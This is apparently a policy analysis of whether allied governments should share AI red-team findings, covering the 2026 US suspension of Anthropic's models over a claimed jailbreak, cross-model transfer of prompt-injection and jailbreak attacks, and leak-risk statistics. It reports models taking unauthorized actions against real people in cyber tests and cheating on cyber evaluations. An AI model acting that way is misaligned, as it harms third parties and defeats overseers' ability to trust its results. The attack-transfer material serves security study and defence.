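An administration official told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. The administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) later reported that Amazon had raised concerns about Anthropic's safety with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, so Amazon may have been the company that claimed the jailbreak.

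According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter contained no details of the security concern, and officials had described a jailbreak only verbally. Anthropic said the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The company had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It said the technique had turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any jailbreak.

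Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the problem minor, and the government does not appear to have published its evidence. But if the company's account is accurate, the government ordered it to withdraw a product without giving it the finding in writing, even though only the developer could have repaired the model. That is a bad sign for allies that hope to receive such findings.

Before Fable's launch, UK AISI, the US government, outside firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. The order ended Britain's permission to use the model after three days, even though Britain had helped test it. It presumably stopped further British testing too, but UK AISI could still read the results it already had.

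### Britain's request and the end of the order

The British government asked Washington for an exemption. One source said there was "zero chance" of special treatment, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, which took the quotation from the Telegraph. American officials indicated that if they relaxed the order, they would probably do so for every country at once. Prime Minister Keir Starmer was expected to raise the matter with Trump at the G7 summit in France.

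On June 26, Anthropic said the government had allowed it to release Mythos 5 to a group of trusted companies and agencies, all of them American. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became available around the world the next day. To end the dispute, Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Britain does not appear to have received an exemption during the 18 days the restrictions were in force.

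City AM also repeats a report that the administration wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether and did not mean to single out Britain or Europe. That is plausible, because the order did lead to a complete withdrawal. But American organizations then regained access to Mythos 5 first, while allies had to wait for the general release. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it within days.

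The order may also have weakened allied defenses. Dozens of cybersecurity experts signed an open letter warning that Western networks could become less secure if legitimate researchers lost these tools. On June 22, the Five Eyes cyber agencies urged organizations to use AI in their defenses. The order was still in force and barred citizens of four of the five countries from using the two models, which Anthropic had shut off for all its customers. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) calls the agencies' partnership "deep and transparent," referring to how they share information about threats. That sharing may well have continued as usual.

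### How the order differed from NOFORN

Like a NOFORN marking, the order restricted access by nationality. It applied equally to a Russian hacker and a British official with a high clearance, even if the official worked in Virginia. Both systems also allow exceptions. The agency that produced a NOFORN document can agree to release it, and the Commerce Department could have licensed a particular user.

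The comparison is flawed because the two restrictions deprive an ally of different things. NOFORN would have kept American findings about Fable from the British but left them free to use the model. The export order cut off access to the model itself, without restricting any reports. NOFORN can be more dangerous for an ally, because its staff may go on relying on a model without knowing about its flaws.

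NOFORN also does not restrict American readers, whereas Anthropic responded to the order by cutting off its American customers too. NOFORN applies to information the government controls, while the order applied to a private company's product.

NOFORN and export rules may define foreigners differently. NOFORN bars permanent residents of the United States from access, but export rules generally treat them like citizens. Anthropic described the order as covering "any foreign national" and Axios as covering "all foreign persons," so it is unclear whether an engineer with a green card could have kept working on the model.

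An official who worries about leaks might agree to let an ally use a model long before agreeing to release findings about its weaknesses. A company can cut off access to a model on its own servers within hours and restore it later, as Anthropic did in June, but an ally that has read a report will still know what it said.

### Mythos 5.1

On September 1, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to give UK AISI the model for testing before release, although similar American organizations had received it. According to ITPro, this was the first time UK AISI had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

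British officials told the Financial Times that they saw signs of a wider "protectionist" shift among American technology companies. Nobody has confirmed that Washington asked Anthropic to keep the model in the United States, though it would be natural to suspect this after the events of June. Anthropic did not reply to ITPro's request for an explanation.

UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier, so a general American ban on British testing is unlikely. Pressure on Anthropic alone remains possible, since eWeek reported that only selected American organizations could use Mythos 5.1 at first.

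Anthropic may also have had its own reasons. In early August, UK AISI disclosed that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its cyber tests. The institute changed its procedures, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). A company might hesitate to send the institute its next model after such an incident, but no report links the two events.

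Whatever the reason, the timing of a test affects what it can achieve. UK AISI could still find flaws in Mythos 5.1 after release, but by then it was too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before anyone used the model.

### What allies still share

A week before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, home affairs and security ministers from the Five Eyes countries met in Sydney. They committed in their communiqué, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026), to work with industry on "enabling timely access to frontier models." They also discussed which model characteristics might warrant extra government scrutiny and shared lessons from national tabletop exercises on AI.

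In the communiqué, the ministers did not promise to share test results or define "timely." The wording on access emphasizes secure innovation and cyber security, which seems closer to using models than to red-teaming them. The companies would also have to cooperate, and Britain could not have used the text to demand Mythos 5.1.

On May 25, Britain and Australia signed a memorandum under which their AI institutes will share information on the capabilities of advanced models, exchange research findings and work together on testing methods. Staff may also move between the institutes, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

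The memorandum between Britain and Australia is the clearest recent example of allies agreeing to read each other's results. Australia was still setting up its institute when it signed, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Most of the findings will therefore presumably come from Britain at first. The published summaries don't cover findings that depend on a company's confidential information. OpenAI let UK AISI see how its safeguards work, but it may not have agreed to let the institute share that information with Australia.

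Published reports avoid much of this problem. UK AISI has kept publishing reports on American models throughout 2026. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, and in October it examined why Mythos 5 had done something similar during a test.

In the spring, UK AISI had also published evaluations of the hacking abilities of two American models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish. In July the institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so allies should read the scores with some caution.

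Anyone can therefore read British assessments of the cyber capabilities of two American models, though the American government's benchmark for them is secret. An Australian official doesn't need a disclosure decision from Washington or access to GPT-5.5 to learn that the model can complete a simulated attack. The two evaluations cover what the models can do, so they are less useful for judging how well the safeguards hold. UK AISI also depends on the companies for early access and for details of their safeguards, and a company can refuse, as Anthropic reportedly did with Mythos 5.1.

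## What a finding is worth to an ally and to an adversary

The rules on markings, disclosure and consent determine whether an ally may read a red-team report, but not how much the report would help that ally or how much harm it would do in an enemy's hands.

The argument for pooling, in which allies routinely give each other their red-team findings, has four premises:

1. Allies run the same systems, or similar ones.
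2. A weakness in one model often appears in others.
3. An ally that receives a warning can act on it.
4. The ally would not have found the weakness in time on its own.

The second premise matters only for allies whose systems differ. The third and fourth must always hold, because if either fails, the ally learns something it cannot use or would soon have known anyway.

### Shared systems

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, is the clearest public example of a shared military AI system. It combines data from many sources to help commanders follow a battle, choose targets and plan. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), NATO completed the purchase on March 25, 2025, only six months after setting out what it needed. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reported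 that US combatant commands already used Maven heavily.

Maven has spread since then. In August 2025 the Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which directs NATO exercises from Norway, trained staff to use it. By March 2026 it was running at two major NATO headquarters, in Belgium and the Netherlands, and a NATO admiral said the alliance was installing it in all its operational headquarters, according to *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System by end of May* (Rozouvan, 2026). *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reported that Poland signed its own contract in November. The deal is worth $300 million and covers every branch of the Polish military, according to *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (Udinmwen, 2026).

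The first premise therefore holds for Maven as a product, but a weakness is in a particular part of it. NCIA describes the AI in NATO's version, which includes language models and other kinds of machine learning, as "customized." The American, NATO and Polish versions may use different models, data and access settings. A flaw in Palantir's common code would probably affect all three, while a mistake in one headquarters' access settings might affect nobody else. Poland would need to know which part failed and whether its own version contains that part to tell whether an American finding applies to it.

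As a common supplier, Palantir could also repair its software for every customer without any government showing its report to another, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. But the update might arrive late at headquarters on closed networks, and until then their staff would be relying on a system that another government knew to be faulty.

### How far weaknesses carry over

For allies with different systems, the best measurements come from the contest to hijack AI agents that CAISI summarized. The full results are in Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The organizers selected 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model and replayed them against all 13 contest models and two others. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten:

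| Model the attack first beat | Success rate when replayed on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust | 44–81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

These figures may be somewhat high because contestants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next. The top row is also based on only 44 attacks. Even so, the owner of a weaker model seems to have much more to learn from an ally with a stronger one than the reverse, so a swap of reports could be lopsided even if both governments share everything.

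A newer version of a model may inherit its predecessor's weaknesses. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest, was vulnerable to 16% of the replayed attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite the improvement, an ally that had just installed Gemini 3 Pro would still have had reason to read a report on the old version.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an earlier contest. Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and more than 60,000 of the attacks succeeded. Models from the same developer tended to have the same weaknesses, which the paper calls "a risk of correlated failures." If several allies build their tools on one company's models, a single attack could work against all of them.

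*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026), a smaller study, is the main evidence against the second premise. Mitra used a program to evolve prompts for getting harmful answers from each of four generations of Google's Gemma models, then tried each generation's prompts on the other three. The prompts worked 1.4–7.9% of the time on those other generations, compared with 12.3–33.7% on the generation they had evolved against.

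The two sets of percentages are not directly comparable, because Dziemian and colleagues replayed only attacks that had already worked on at least one model, whereas Mitra replayed whole collections, including prompts that had failed on the original model. A fairer figure to compare is that Gemma 3's collection succeeded about seven times on Gemma 4 for every hundred times it succeeded on Gemma 3, which is still far below the rates for attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

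The studies also tested different things. Whether a chatbot can be persuaded to answer a forbidden question may depend on the details of its safety training, while an agent that obeys instructions hidden in an email has a more basic problem that many models share. Mitra's results are less certain because the study used only three runs per generation and relied on an AI judge. A larger model confirmed 74% of that judge's harmful labels.

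Neither study tested image software, and the nearest evidence for the drone is much older. *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, found that images altered to fool one classifier often fooled others with a different design or different training data. But the researchers altered digital images directly, whereas a disguise on a real vehicle has to work from changing angles and in changing light, so it may be less likely to fool other classifiers too.

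How long an ally needs to test its own system for a weakness depends on what it has received. In Mitra's study, evolving a collection of attacks took about four hours, and replaying a finished collection on another model took about eight minutes. An ally with the material to reproduce an attack could therefore check its own model in minutes instead of repeating the search.

### What several test teams can find together

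Pooling also lets each ally benefit from searches it did not run. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. It assumes a system has 100 weaknesses and each allied team finds 30 of them.

| Teams pooling their findings | Teams search independently | Teams partly overlap | Teams all find the same ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 51 | 39 | 30 |
| 3 | 66 | 46 | 30 |
| 5 | 83 | 59 | 30 |

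In the second column, each team has a 70% chance of missing any given weakness, so the chance that all five miss it is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%. Together they find about 83% of the weaknesses. In the third column, every team finds the same 20 easy weaknesses, plus 10 of the remaining 80 at random. In the last column, pooling adds nothing.

Even with fully independent teams, the gains shrink quickly. The second team adds 21 weaknesses and the fifth only seven. Three teams find about four-fifths of what five would. This favors pooling in small groups, because every added government is another that could leak a report.

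Real teams probably fall somewhere in the middle. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave ten fairly cheap AI models the source files containing known software flaws and asked them to find the flaws. No single run found most of them, but repeated runs together did. The same number of runs found more flaws when split across different models than when repeated with one, because the flaws each model missed only partly overlapped.

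Allies can make their searches more independent by testing under different conditions. Stanley-Lockman (2021) argues in *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* that more varied test environments make military AI more reliable, and that allies have better reason to trust a system that copes with an unfamiliar environment. Norwegian testers might discover that snow hides vehicles from the drone's software, and Australian testers might discover that red dust does, while tests at a range in Virginia would probably reveal neither problem.

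The United States already had agreements that could support this. In 2021 it had bilateral test and evaluation agreements with 11 countries, including Australia, Britain and Norway, and a joint program with the rest of the Five Eyes. These let countries pay to use each other's test facilities and assign staff to work in them. Neither Japan nor Poland was on the list, although either may have joined since.

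Pooling could gradually lose its benefits if every team reads the others' reports before it starts, because they may all begin looking in the same places and move the alliance toward the last column of the table. Teams would do better to test first and compare findings afterward.

### Whether an ally can act on a warning

A finding protects nobody until someone acts on it. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming is just a performance unless the organization tracks each problem, ranks it by risk, reduces it and checks that the fix has not caused new problems. An ally would have to do all this with a report it did not write, about a system that may be configured differently from its own.

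Ordinary software is often quick to repair. The developers of Linux, the open-source operating system, normally publish a security fix as soon as they have a sound one. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* allows a delay of up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

A trained model has no faulty line of code to change, so developers usually train it further on the kind of case it gets wrong. For the drone, the developer would have to photograph disguised vehicles from many angles, label the pictures, retrain the software, and check that it had not become worse at finding ordinary vehicles. The Navy would then have to approve the new version and load it onto every aircraft. This could take months, and an enemy could respond by changing the disguise.

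An ally also cannot assume that a new version will be safer. In Mitra's study, the evolved prompts succeeded 33.7% of the time against Gemma 3 and 19.0% against its predecessor, Gemma 2. Every run against Gemma 3 had a higher success rate than any run against Gemma 2. Three runs per model are too few for a firm conclusion, but the results are a good reason to repeat old tests after each update.

Changing how people use the system is often faster. Dziemian and colleagues recommend defenses outside the model, such as limiting what an agent may do and keeping untrusted text from influencing its decisions. A drone unit could check suspicious roads with a thermal camera or have a person watch all the video. These measures take time and staff, but they do not require the developer's help or a detailed account of the attack.

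A failure rate alone can change a decision. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 50% chance that a disguised vehicle is on a road, and the software never reports a vehicle that isn't there. If the software detects 92% of vehicles, a report of an empty road cuts the chance of a hidden one to about 7%. If it detects only 41%, the chance is still about 37%. A commander who believed the detection rate was 92% might send troops down the road, but probably wouldn't after learning it was 41%.

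The value of a fix also depends on how many weaknesses remain. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, a blog post from a company that sells security testing, points out that fixing one flaw out of six is a real improvement, while fixing one out of 6,000 makes almost no difference. In the hijacking contest, successful attacks accumulated at a fairly steady rate, with no sign that contestants were running out of them. Many were variations on the same idea, but the steady rate still suggests that an ally gains little by blocking one prompt. It would gain more from a description of the whole family of attacks.

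### Whether the ally would have found it anyway

The fourth premise depends on the rediscovery rate, which is how often a second party independently finds a weakness that the first has kept secret. Two American studies tried to measure this for ordinary software in 2017. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, examined more than 200 exploits for flaws unknown to the software's makers. It estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year. The average exploit remained usable for almost seven years.

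Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated a much higher rate in *Taking Stock*. They studied more than 4,300 flaws in web browsers, Android and other popular software, and estimated that different people independently found 15–20% of them at least twice within a year. The figures probably differ because RAND counted exploits that a private group had kept secret, whereas *Taking Stock* counted flaws in software that many researchers were already searching.

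Either figure would have supported sharing in 2017. If the chance that someone else finds a flaw within a year is at most one in five, an ally that isn't told about the flaw will probably not find it in time.

AI has made both estimates out of date, at least for code that anyone can read. In comments quoted by Willison (2026), longtime Linux developer Willy Tarreau said that the project's security list used to receive two or three reports a week and by early 2026 was getting five to ten a day. The list was also getting duplicate reports from different people every day, which he called "something that never happened before." Linux now tells researchers to treat any bug they found with AI as public, because several people tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Linux creator Linus Torvalds wrote that these bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret," according to Tom's Hardware's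 *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*.

Harder flaws are more difficult for models to find. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three models on six bugs linked to Anthropic's Mythos, with three attempts per bug. GPT-5.5 found three, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Companies have released stronger models since that test in the spring, so the numbers would probably be higher today. Cheaper models did better in *HoF-Bench*, but the researchers had given them the files that contained the flaws. A finding that names the right file saves any reader part of the search.

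The surge also affects some kinds of flaws more than others. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) identifies a class of vulnerability that accounts for most documented AI discoveries. That class made up 17.3% of the vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and September 2026. No new estimate of the overall rediscovery rate appears to have replaced the 2017 figures.

More people can now find flaws, including people with no track record. *SoK* (2026) reports that first-time finders received 70% of the credits for recent discoveries in public vulnerability records, up from 51% in 2025. But it also concludes that code owners have gained the most from AI so far. Disclosures by software vendors have recently grown faster than disclosures by outsiders, reversing the earlier trend.

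That advantage for owners matters for military systems. Anyone can download Linux and search it for weaknesses, but an enemy cannot do that with the drone's image software unless it has stolen or captured a copy. Without one, it would have to try disguises in the field and work out from what happened next whether they had fooled the software. Britain owns the drone and could test it directly, although it may not have the model's weights or the American photographs. So the British are more likely than the enemy to rediscover the weakness, if they have enough testers and happen to look for it.

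The premise is weakest for the ordinary code around the model, such as the software in the drone's ground station. If that code uses open-source components, Britain and an enemy could both soon find the same flaw with AI tools, and the warning would lose most of its value within days or weeks. The premise is stronger for a weakness that testers can find only with real vehicles, real aircraft and a test range.

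*AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that researchers traced 1,061 vulnerabilities from the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery, and that attackers are known to have exploited only 14 of them, or 1.3%. Those figures leave out attacks that nobody noticed, and a spy agency would try hard to keep its attacks hidden. Still, they suggest that most findings are worth little to an attacker and that sharing them therefore carries little risk.

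For exploited flaws, the median time from public disclosure to the first confirmed attack has fallen from 120 days to 80 in a year. Under the Navy's 2007 manual, a foreign request that needed an exception could take more than 80 days. This is only a rough comparison, because the two periods start at different moments. Even so, a foreign disclosure process that takes half a year may deliver a warning about ordinary software after the attack it was meant to prevent.

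### Why the same properties help an enemy

Most of what makes a finding valuable to an ally also makes it valuable to an enemy. If a weakness affects many systems, a warning protects more allies, but a leak also exposes more of them. Both the ally and the enemy would probably have missed a hard-to-find weakness without the report. If the report includes material that reproduces the attack, British engineers can use it to check their drones in minutes, and enemy engineers who obtain it can check their disguise just as quickly.

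The speed of repair is the main exception. A quick fix makes the warning more useful to the ally and soon makes a leaked report useless to the enemy. Until the problem is fixed, the enemy can use what it has learned, while the ally can only work around it.

Peter Swire, an American law professor who had been a White House privacy official, set out a more general version of this trade-off in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). Swire asks how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, and names the four possible combinations:

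| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Openness makes sense in the open-source case, where attackers learn little new and many outsiders can suggest repairs. A convoy's route is an example of the military case, where secrecy makes sense because outsiders cannot improve the route but can use it to ambush the convoy. In the information-sharing case, disclosure greatly helps both attackers and defenders, so the decision is hard.

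The drone report falls into more than one category. Paragraph 4, on what the rival knows, belongs with military secrets because it would do little to help British engineers repair anything. Paragraph 3, on the method, belongs under information sharing until the drones have the new software, and then moves toward open source. Giving the report to a few chosen allies is meant to help defenders a lot without helping attackers at all, and it works for as long as those allies keep the secret.

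Swire also explains why secrecy often protects computer systems badly. A hidden defense works best against a first attack. It loses its value if attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn, unless the defender can change the defense between attempts. Attackers can do all of this to a public chatbot, because thousands of people can probe it every day and post the results.

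The drone is closer to the older military case. An enemy gets few attempts to fool the software and does not see the video, so it may never know whether a vehicle survived because the software missed it or because the operator was looking elsewhere. Secrecy will therefore probably last longer for the drone than for a chatbot. It would end much sooner if the enemy captured an intact drone, or bought the commercial image software that Japan uses and tested disguises on it.

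Swire wrote his model for security in general. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examine how well similar reasoning works for AI. They observe that AI researchers had borrowed the debate over publication from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often favors the defender, and argue that nobody can assume the same for AI research.

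A finding's value to an attacker depends partly on whether the attacker would have got the knowledge anyway and whether it could put that knowledge to use. Its value to a defender depends partly on whether a solution exists, whether anyone has the resources to find it and how hard it is to spread. A company can send a software patch to millions of computers overnight, but a solution that requires people or institutions to change their habits spreads far more slowly.

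Their paper is about publishing research to the world, so it is a stronger argument against posting the drone report online than against giving it to Britain. But the questions about defenders apply to both. The model will be retrained only if someone pays for it, and a new rule for drone crews works only if the crews hear about it and follow it. If neither is likely, an ally would get much less from the report than from an ordinary bug report with a patch attached.

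The owner may also keep a finding secret so that it can use it against an enemy. A weakness that carries over to many systems might work on the enemy's image software too, and the disguise in paragraph 3 could then protect American vehicles. Keeping the finding secret would leave allies' systems exposed along with the enemy's.

### EternalBlue

The NSA did something similar with a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Its EternalBlue exploit let an attacker take control of a computer over a network without the user doing anything. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft. During that time, governments, hospitals and companies in allied countries were running the same vulnerable software.

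A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing NSA tools in August 2016. How it obtained them is still not publicly known. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft once it realized that EternalBlue was at risk. Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the exploit on April 14.

The fix came first, but many organizations did not install it. On May 12, 59 days after the patch, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked users' files and demanded a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's trusts, the bodies that run hospitals. The health service's technology agency had told them to apply the patch in March and April. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea. In late June, attackers used EternalBlue again in NotPetya,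 which did billions of dollars of damage.

The case partly supports the argument for pooling. Windows was among the most widely shared systems, and five years of silence left allies exposed to a flaw that one of their closest partners understood thoroughly. It is not public whether the NSA told British intelligence about the flaw. If it did, the warning evidently did not lead to a patch for British hospitals.

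However, it counts against the third premise. The hospitals had a clear warning and a free, tested repair, and many still failed to act within two months. An ally that received the drone report might also fail to act in time, especially if the repair meant grounding aircraft during a war.

EternalBlue was also a ready-to-use attack tool, so its leak was more dangerous than the leak of most red-team findings would be. A closer equivalent would be the altered images and code that reproduce the drone's failure. But Microsoft was able to write a patch before the exploit became public, and anyone who installed it was safe from WannaCry's method of spreading. If paragraph 3 leaked before the developer had retrained the image software, allies would have no fix to install.

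## Whether more readers mean more leaks

Officials who oppose pooling can accept that allies would benefit from the drone report. Their objection is that every government that receives it is another place it could leak from, and an enemy needs only one copy. The argument has four premises:

1. Every additional reader or network adds some chance of exposure.
2. Allied readers and networks are no safer than the owner's.
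3. An enemy that obtained a leaked finding would exploit it.
4. The expected harm from the added risk is greater than the benefit of sharing.

The third premise holds for at least paragraph 3 of the drone report, since an enemy could use the method until the developer retrained the software. The other premises are harder to judge because they depend on how often people and networks leak.

### How the chances add up

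Suppose every reader has the same chance, p, of exposing the report each year, whether by spying, talking to a journalist or losing a laptop. If readers behave independently, the chance that all n of them keep it safe is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The same formula works for computer networks, with p as the yearly chance that an enemy breaks into a given network.

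To illustrate with invented numbers, say that each reader has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing the report in a year, and each country's network has a 1% chance of a breach. The risk from readers is then 0.2% a year with 200 of them and 1% with 1,000. The chance of a breach in at least one of five networks is 4.9%. Together, the two risks look like this:

| Yearly chance of a leak (invented numbers) | One network | Five networks |
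|---|---|---|
| 200 readers | 1.2% | 5.1% |
| 1,000 readers | 2.0% | 5.8% |

Adding 800 readers to the same network raises the risk by less than one percentage point, while adding four networks raises it by almost four points. If the real numbers are anything like these, an official worried about leaks should first ask how many networks will hold the report, then how many people will read it.

The formula assumes that networks fail independently, but allies often buy the same software. At the extreme, if every flaw that let an enemy into one network let it into all five, five networks would be no more likely to leak than one.

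It also assumes that all networks are equally secure, whereas a competent enemy will look for the weakest. If four networks each had a 1% chance of a breach and a fifth had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one breach would be almost 9%. The intelligence scholar Jennifer Sims, whom Byman quotes, similarly argues that the least trusted member of a group of allies generally determines the quality of what the others will share. This is one reason governments usually prefer to share intelligence with one partner at a time.

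### Rates from known spies and leaks

The best public data on American spies is in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for a Pentagon research center on personnel security. It uses open sources to examine 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses in that period. Of the 67 who began in 1990 or later, 37 held a security clearance at the time, which is about 1.4 new spies with clearances a year.

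The Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* reports that about 4.25 million people had US clearances in 2015. If that number had stayed the same throughout the period, there would have been about one new known spy a year for every three million cleared people. At that rate, a report with 1,000 readers would have a 0.03% chance each year of being passed on by a spy, a thirtieth of the figure in the illustration.

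The true rate must be higher, because the study could count only spies whom the authorities had caught and publicly identified, which can take decades. In 1983 Cuba recruited Marta Velazquez, a lawyer who went on to work for several US government agencies, and her case became public only in 2013. Half of the 67 recent offenders spied for at least a year, and 12 of the 67 for five years or more. Someone who started in 2014 could easily have still been spying, and so missing from the data, when Herbig finished the study.

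The calculation also leaves out people without clearances, who made up 29 of the 67. Since 1947, 21 of the 62 offenders without clearances had an accomplice with access to classified information. A reader may therefore add risk by passing secrets to a spouse or friend who has no clearance.

On the other hand, 19 of the 67 were intercepted before they could pass on anything.

Leaks to journalists are much more common than known espionage. US agencies refer suspected leaks of classified information to the Justice Department as possible crimes. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2019), agencies made an average of 39 referrals a year from 2009 to 2016, then 120 in 2017 and 88 in 2018. The Intercept (2021) reported 71 in 2019 and 55 in the first nine months of 2020.

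An average of 39 a year is about 1 for every 110,000 cleared people, close to the invented rate of 1 in 100,000. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) counted 4.24 million people eligible for access, which makes the 2019 rate about 1 in 60,000. If leaks could have come only from the 2.95 million who actually had access at the time, the rate was about 1 in 42,000.

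These are rates of reported incidents, and one person can be responsible for several. Agencies also do not refer accidental or insignificant disclosures, and they may never notice some of the others. The number of referrals is also a poor measure of the damage. Agencies made 55 referrals in 2013, the year of Edward Snowden's enormous leak, only nine more than in 2012.

Few leak referrals lead to an investigation. The Justice Department told Congress that the most common obstacle was a failure to identify everyone with authorized access to the leaked information, according to the Federation of American Scientists. When the FBI had enough information to open a case, it identified suspects about half the time.

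If 200 people in one Navy office have read the drone report, investigators can list them and check who printed it. If 1,000 people in five countries have read it, American investigators need four other governments to supply names, and the leaker is more likely to get away with it. Adding readers through pooling could therefore make each existing reader slightly more willing to leak, an effect the formula does not include.

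Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a similar formula to estimate how long large conspiracies could stay secret. He estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed. A National Security Agency surveillance program gave a yearly chance of about 1 in 240,000 per person, and the Tuskegee syphilis study gave almost the same figure. A scandal over forensic evidence at the FBI gave about 1 in 4,100.

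Grimes meant these as minimum rates. He counted all 30,000 NSA employees, for example, although far fewer knew about the program. But he chose only secrets that came out, which makes leaks seem more common than they are. All three cases also involved conduct that an insider might feel morally obliged to expose. Fewer insiders would feel that way about a technical report on an image model's weaknesses, unless the agency had told soldiers that the drone worked well.

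| Evidence | Yearly chance per person | Chance with 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Known spies with US clearances, 1990–2015 | 1 in 3 million | 0.03% |
| Grimes, NSA surveillance | 1 in 240,000 | 0.4% |
| US leak referrals, 2009–2016 | 1 in 110,000 | 0.9% |
| US leak referrals, 2019 | 1 in 60,000 | 1.7% |
| Grimes, FBI forensics | 1 in 4,100 | 22% |

The highest estimate is more than 700 times the lowest, so no single estimate deserves much weight. Most of the rows also measure the chance that a person leaks something, which is greater than the chance that they leak one particular report. An employee who is angry about a war will probably give a journalist documents about the war rather than the drone's test data, but a spy for a rival army would be much more interested in the test data.

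European figures are even harder to turn into a rate. A 2026 study by the Swedish Defence Research Agency covered 70 people convicted of espionage in Europe between 2008 and 2024. Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe* reports that Russia was behind 47 of the cases. The cases came from 20 countries, with a large share in the Baltic region, particularly Estonia, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Espionage in Europe becomes more complex*.

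Seventy convictions in 17 years is about four a year, but the number of Europeans who had access to secrets over that time is unknown. Estonia has a long border with Russia and may be better at catching spies and more willing to prosecute them, so its high share of convictions doesn't necessarily mean that its officials are less trustworthy.

Tom Røseth, a Norwegian intelligence scholar, told Science Norway that the convictions are only "the tip of the iceberg." Many countries' laws date from a time when the police almost had to catch a spy in the act, and encrypted apps now make contacts with a foreign handler nearly impossible to prove. The Swedish Defence Research Agency's *Threat of spies is increasing in Europe* (2022) reports that an earlier Swedish study found 62 people involved in publicly known cases between 2010 and 2021, of whom 42 were convicted. A count of convictions would have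 missed about a third of those people, as well as any undetected spies.

The risk that matters most in the illustration is that spies break into a classified network. Governments don't publish how often this happens, so the 1% is a guess.

### Leaks by allies and by Americans

Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval officer, is the clearest example of an ally leaking shared secrets. He worked at HMCS Trinity, an intelligence center in Halifax that coordinates sharing among the Five Eyes, according to VOA (2021). In 2007 he began selling secrets to Russia, including material from Stone Ghost, a network that the US Defense Intelligence Agency runs for close allies. Canadian police did not act until December 2011, after a tip from the United States.

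A court sentenced Delisle to 20 years in prison and fined him $111,817, the amount he had received for his crimes, according to the Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Sentence in R. v. Delisle* (2013). The Moscow Times' *Canadian Spy Damaged Country's Credibility* reported that a senior Canadian intelligence official told the court there was "a risk we might be cut off of certain intelligence."

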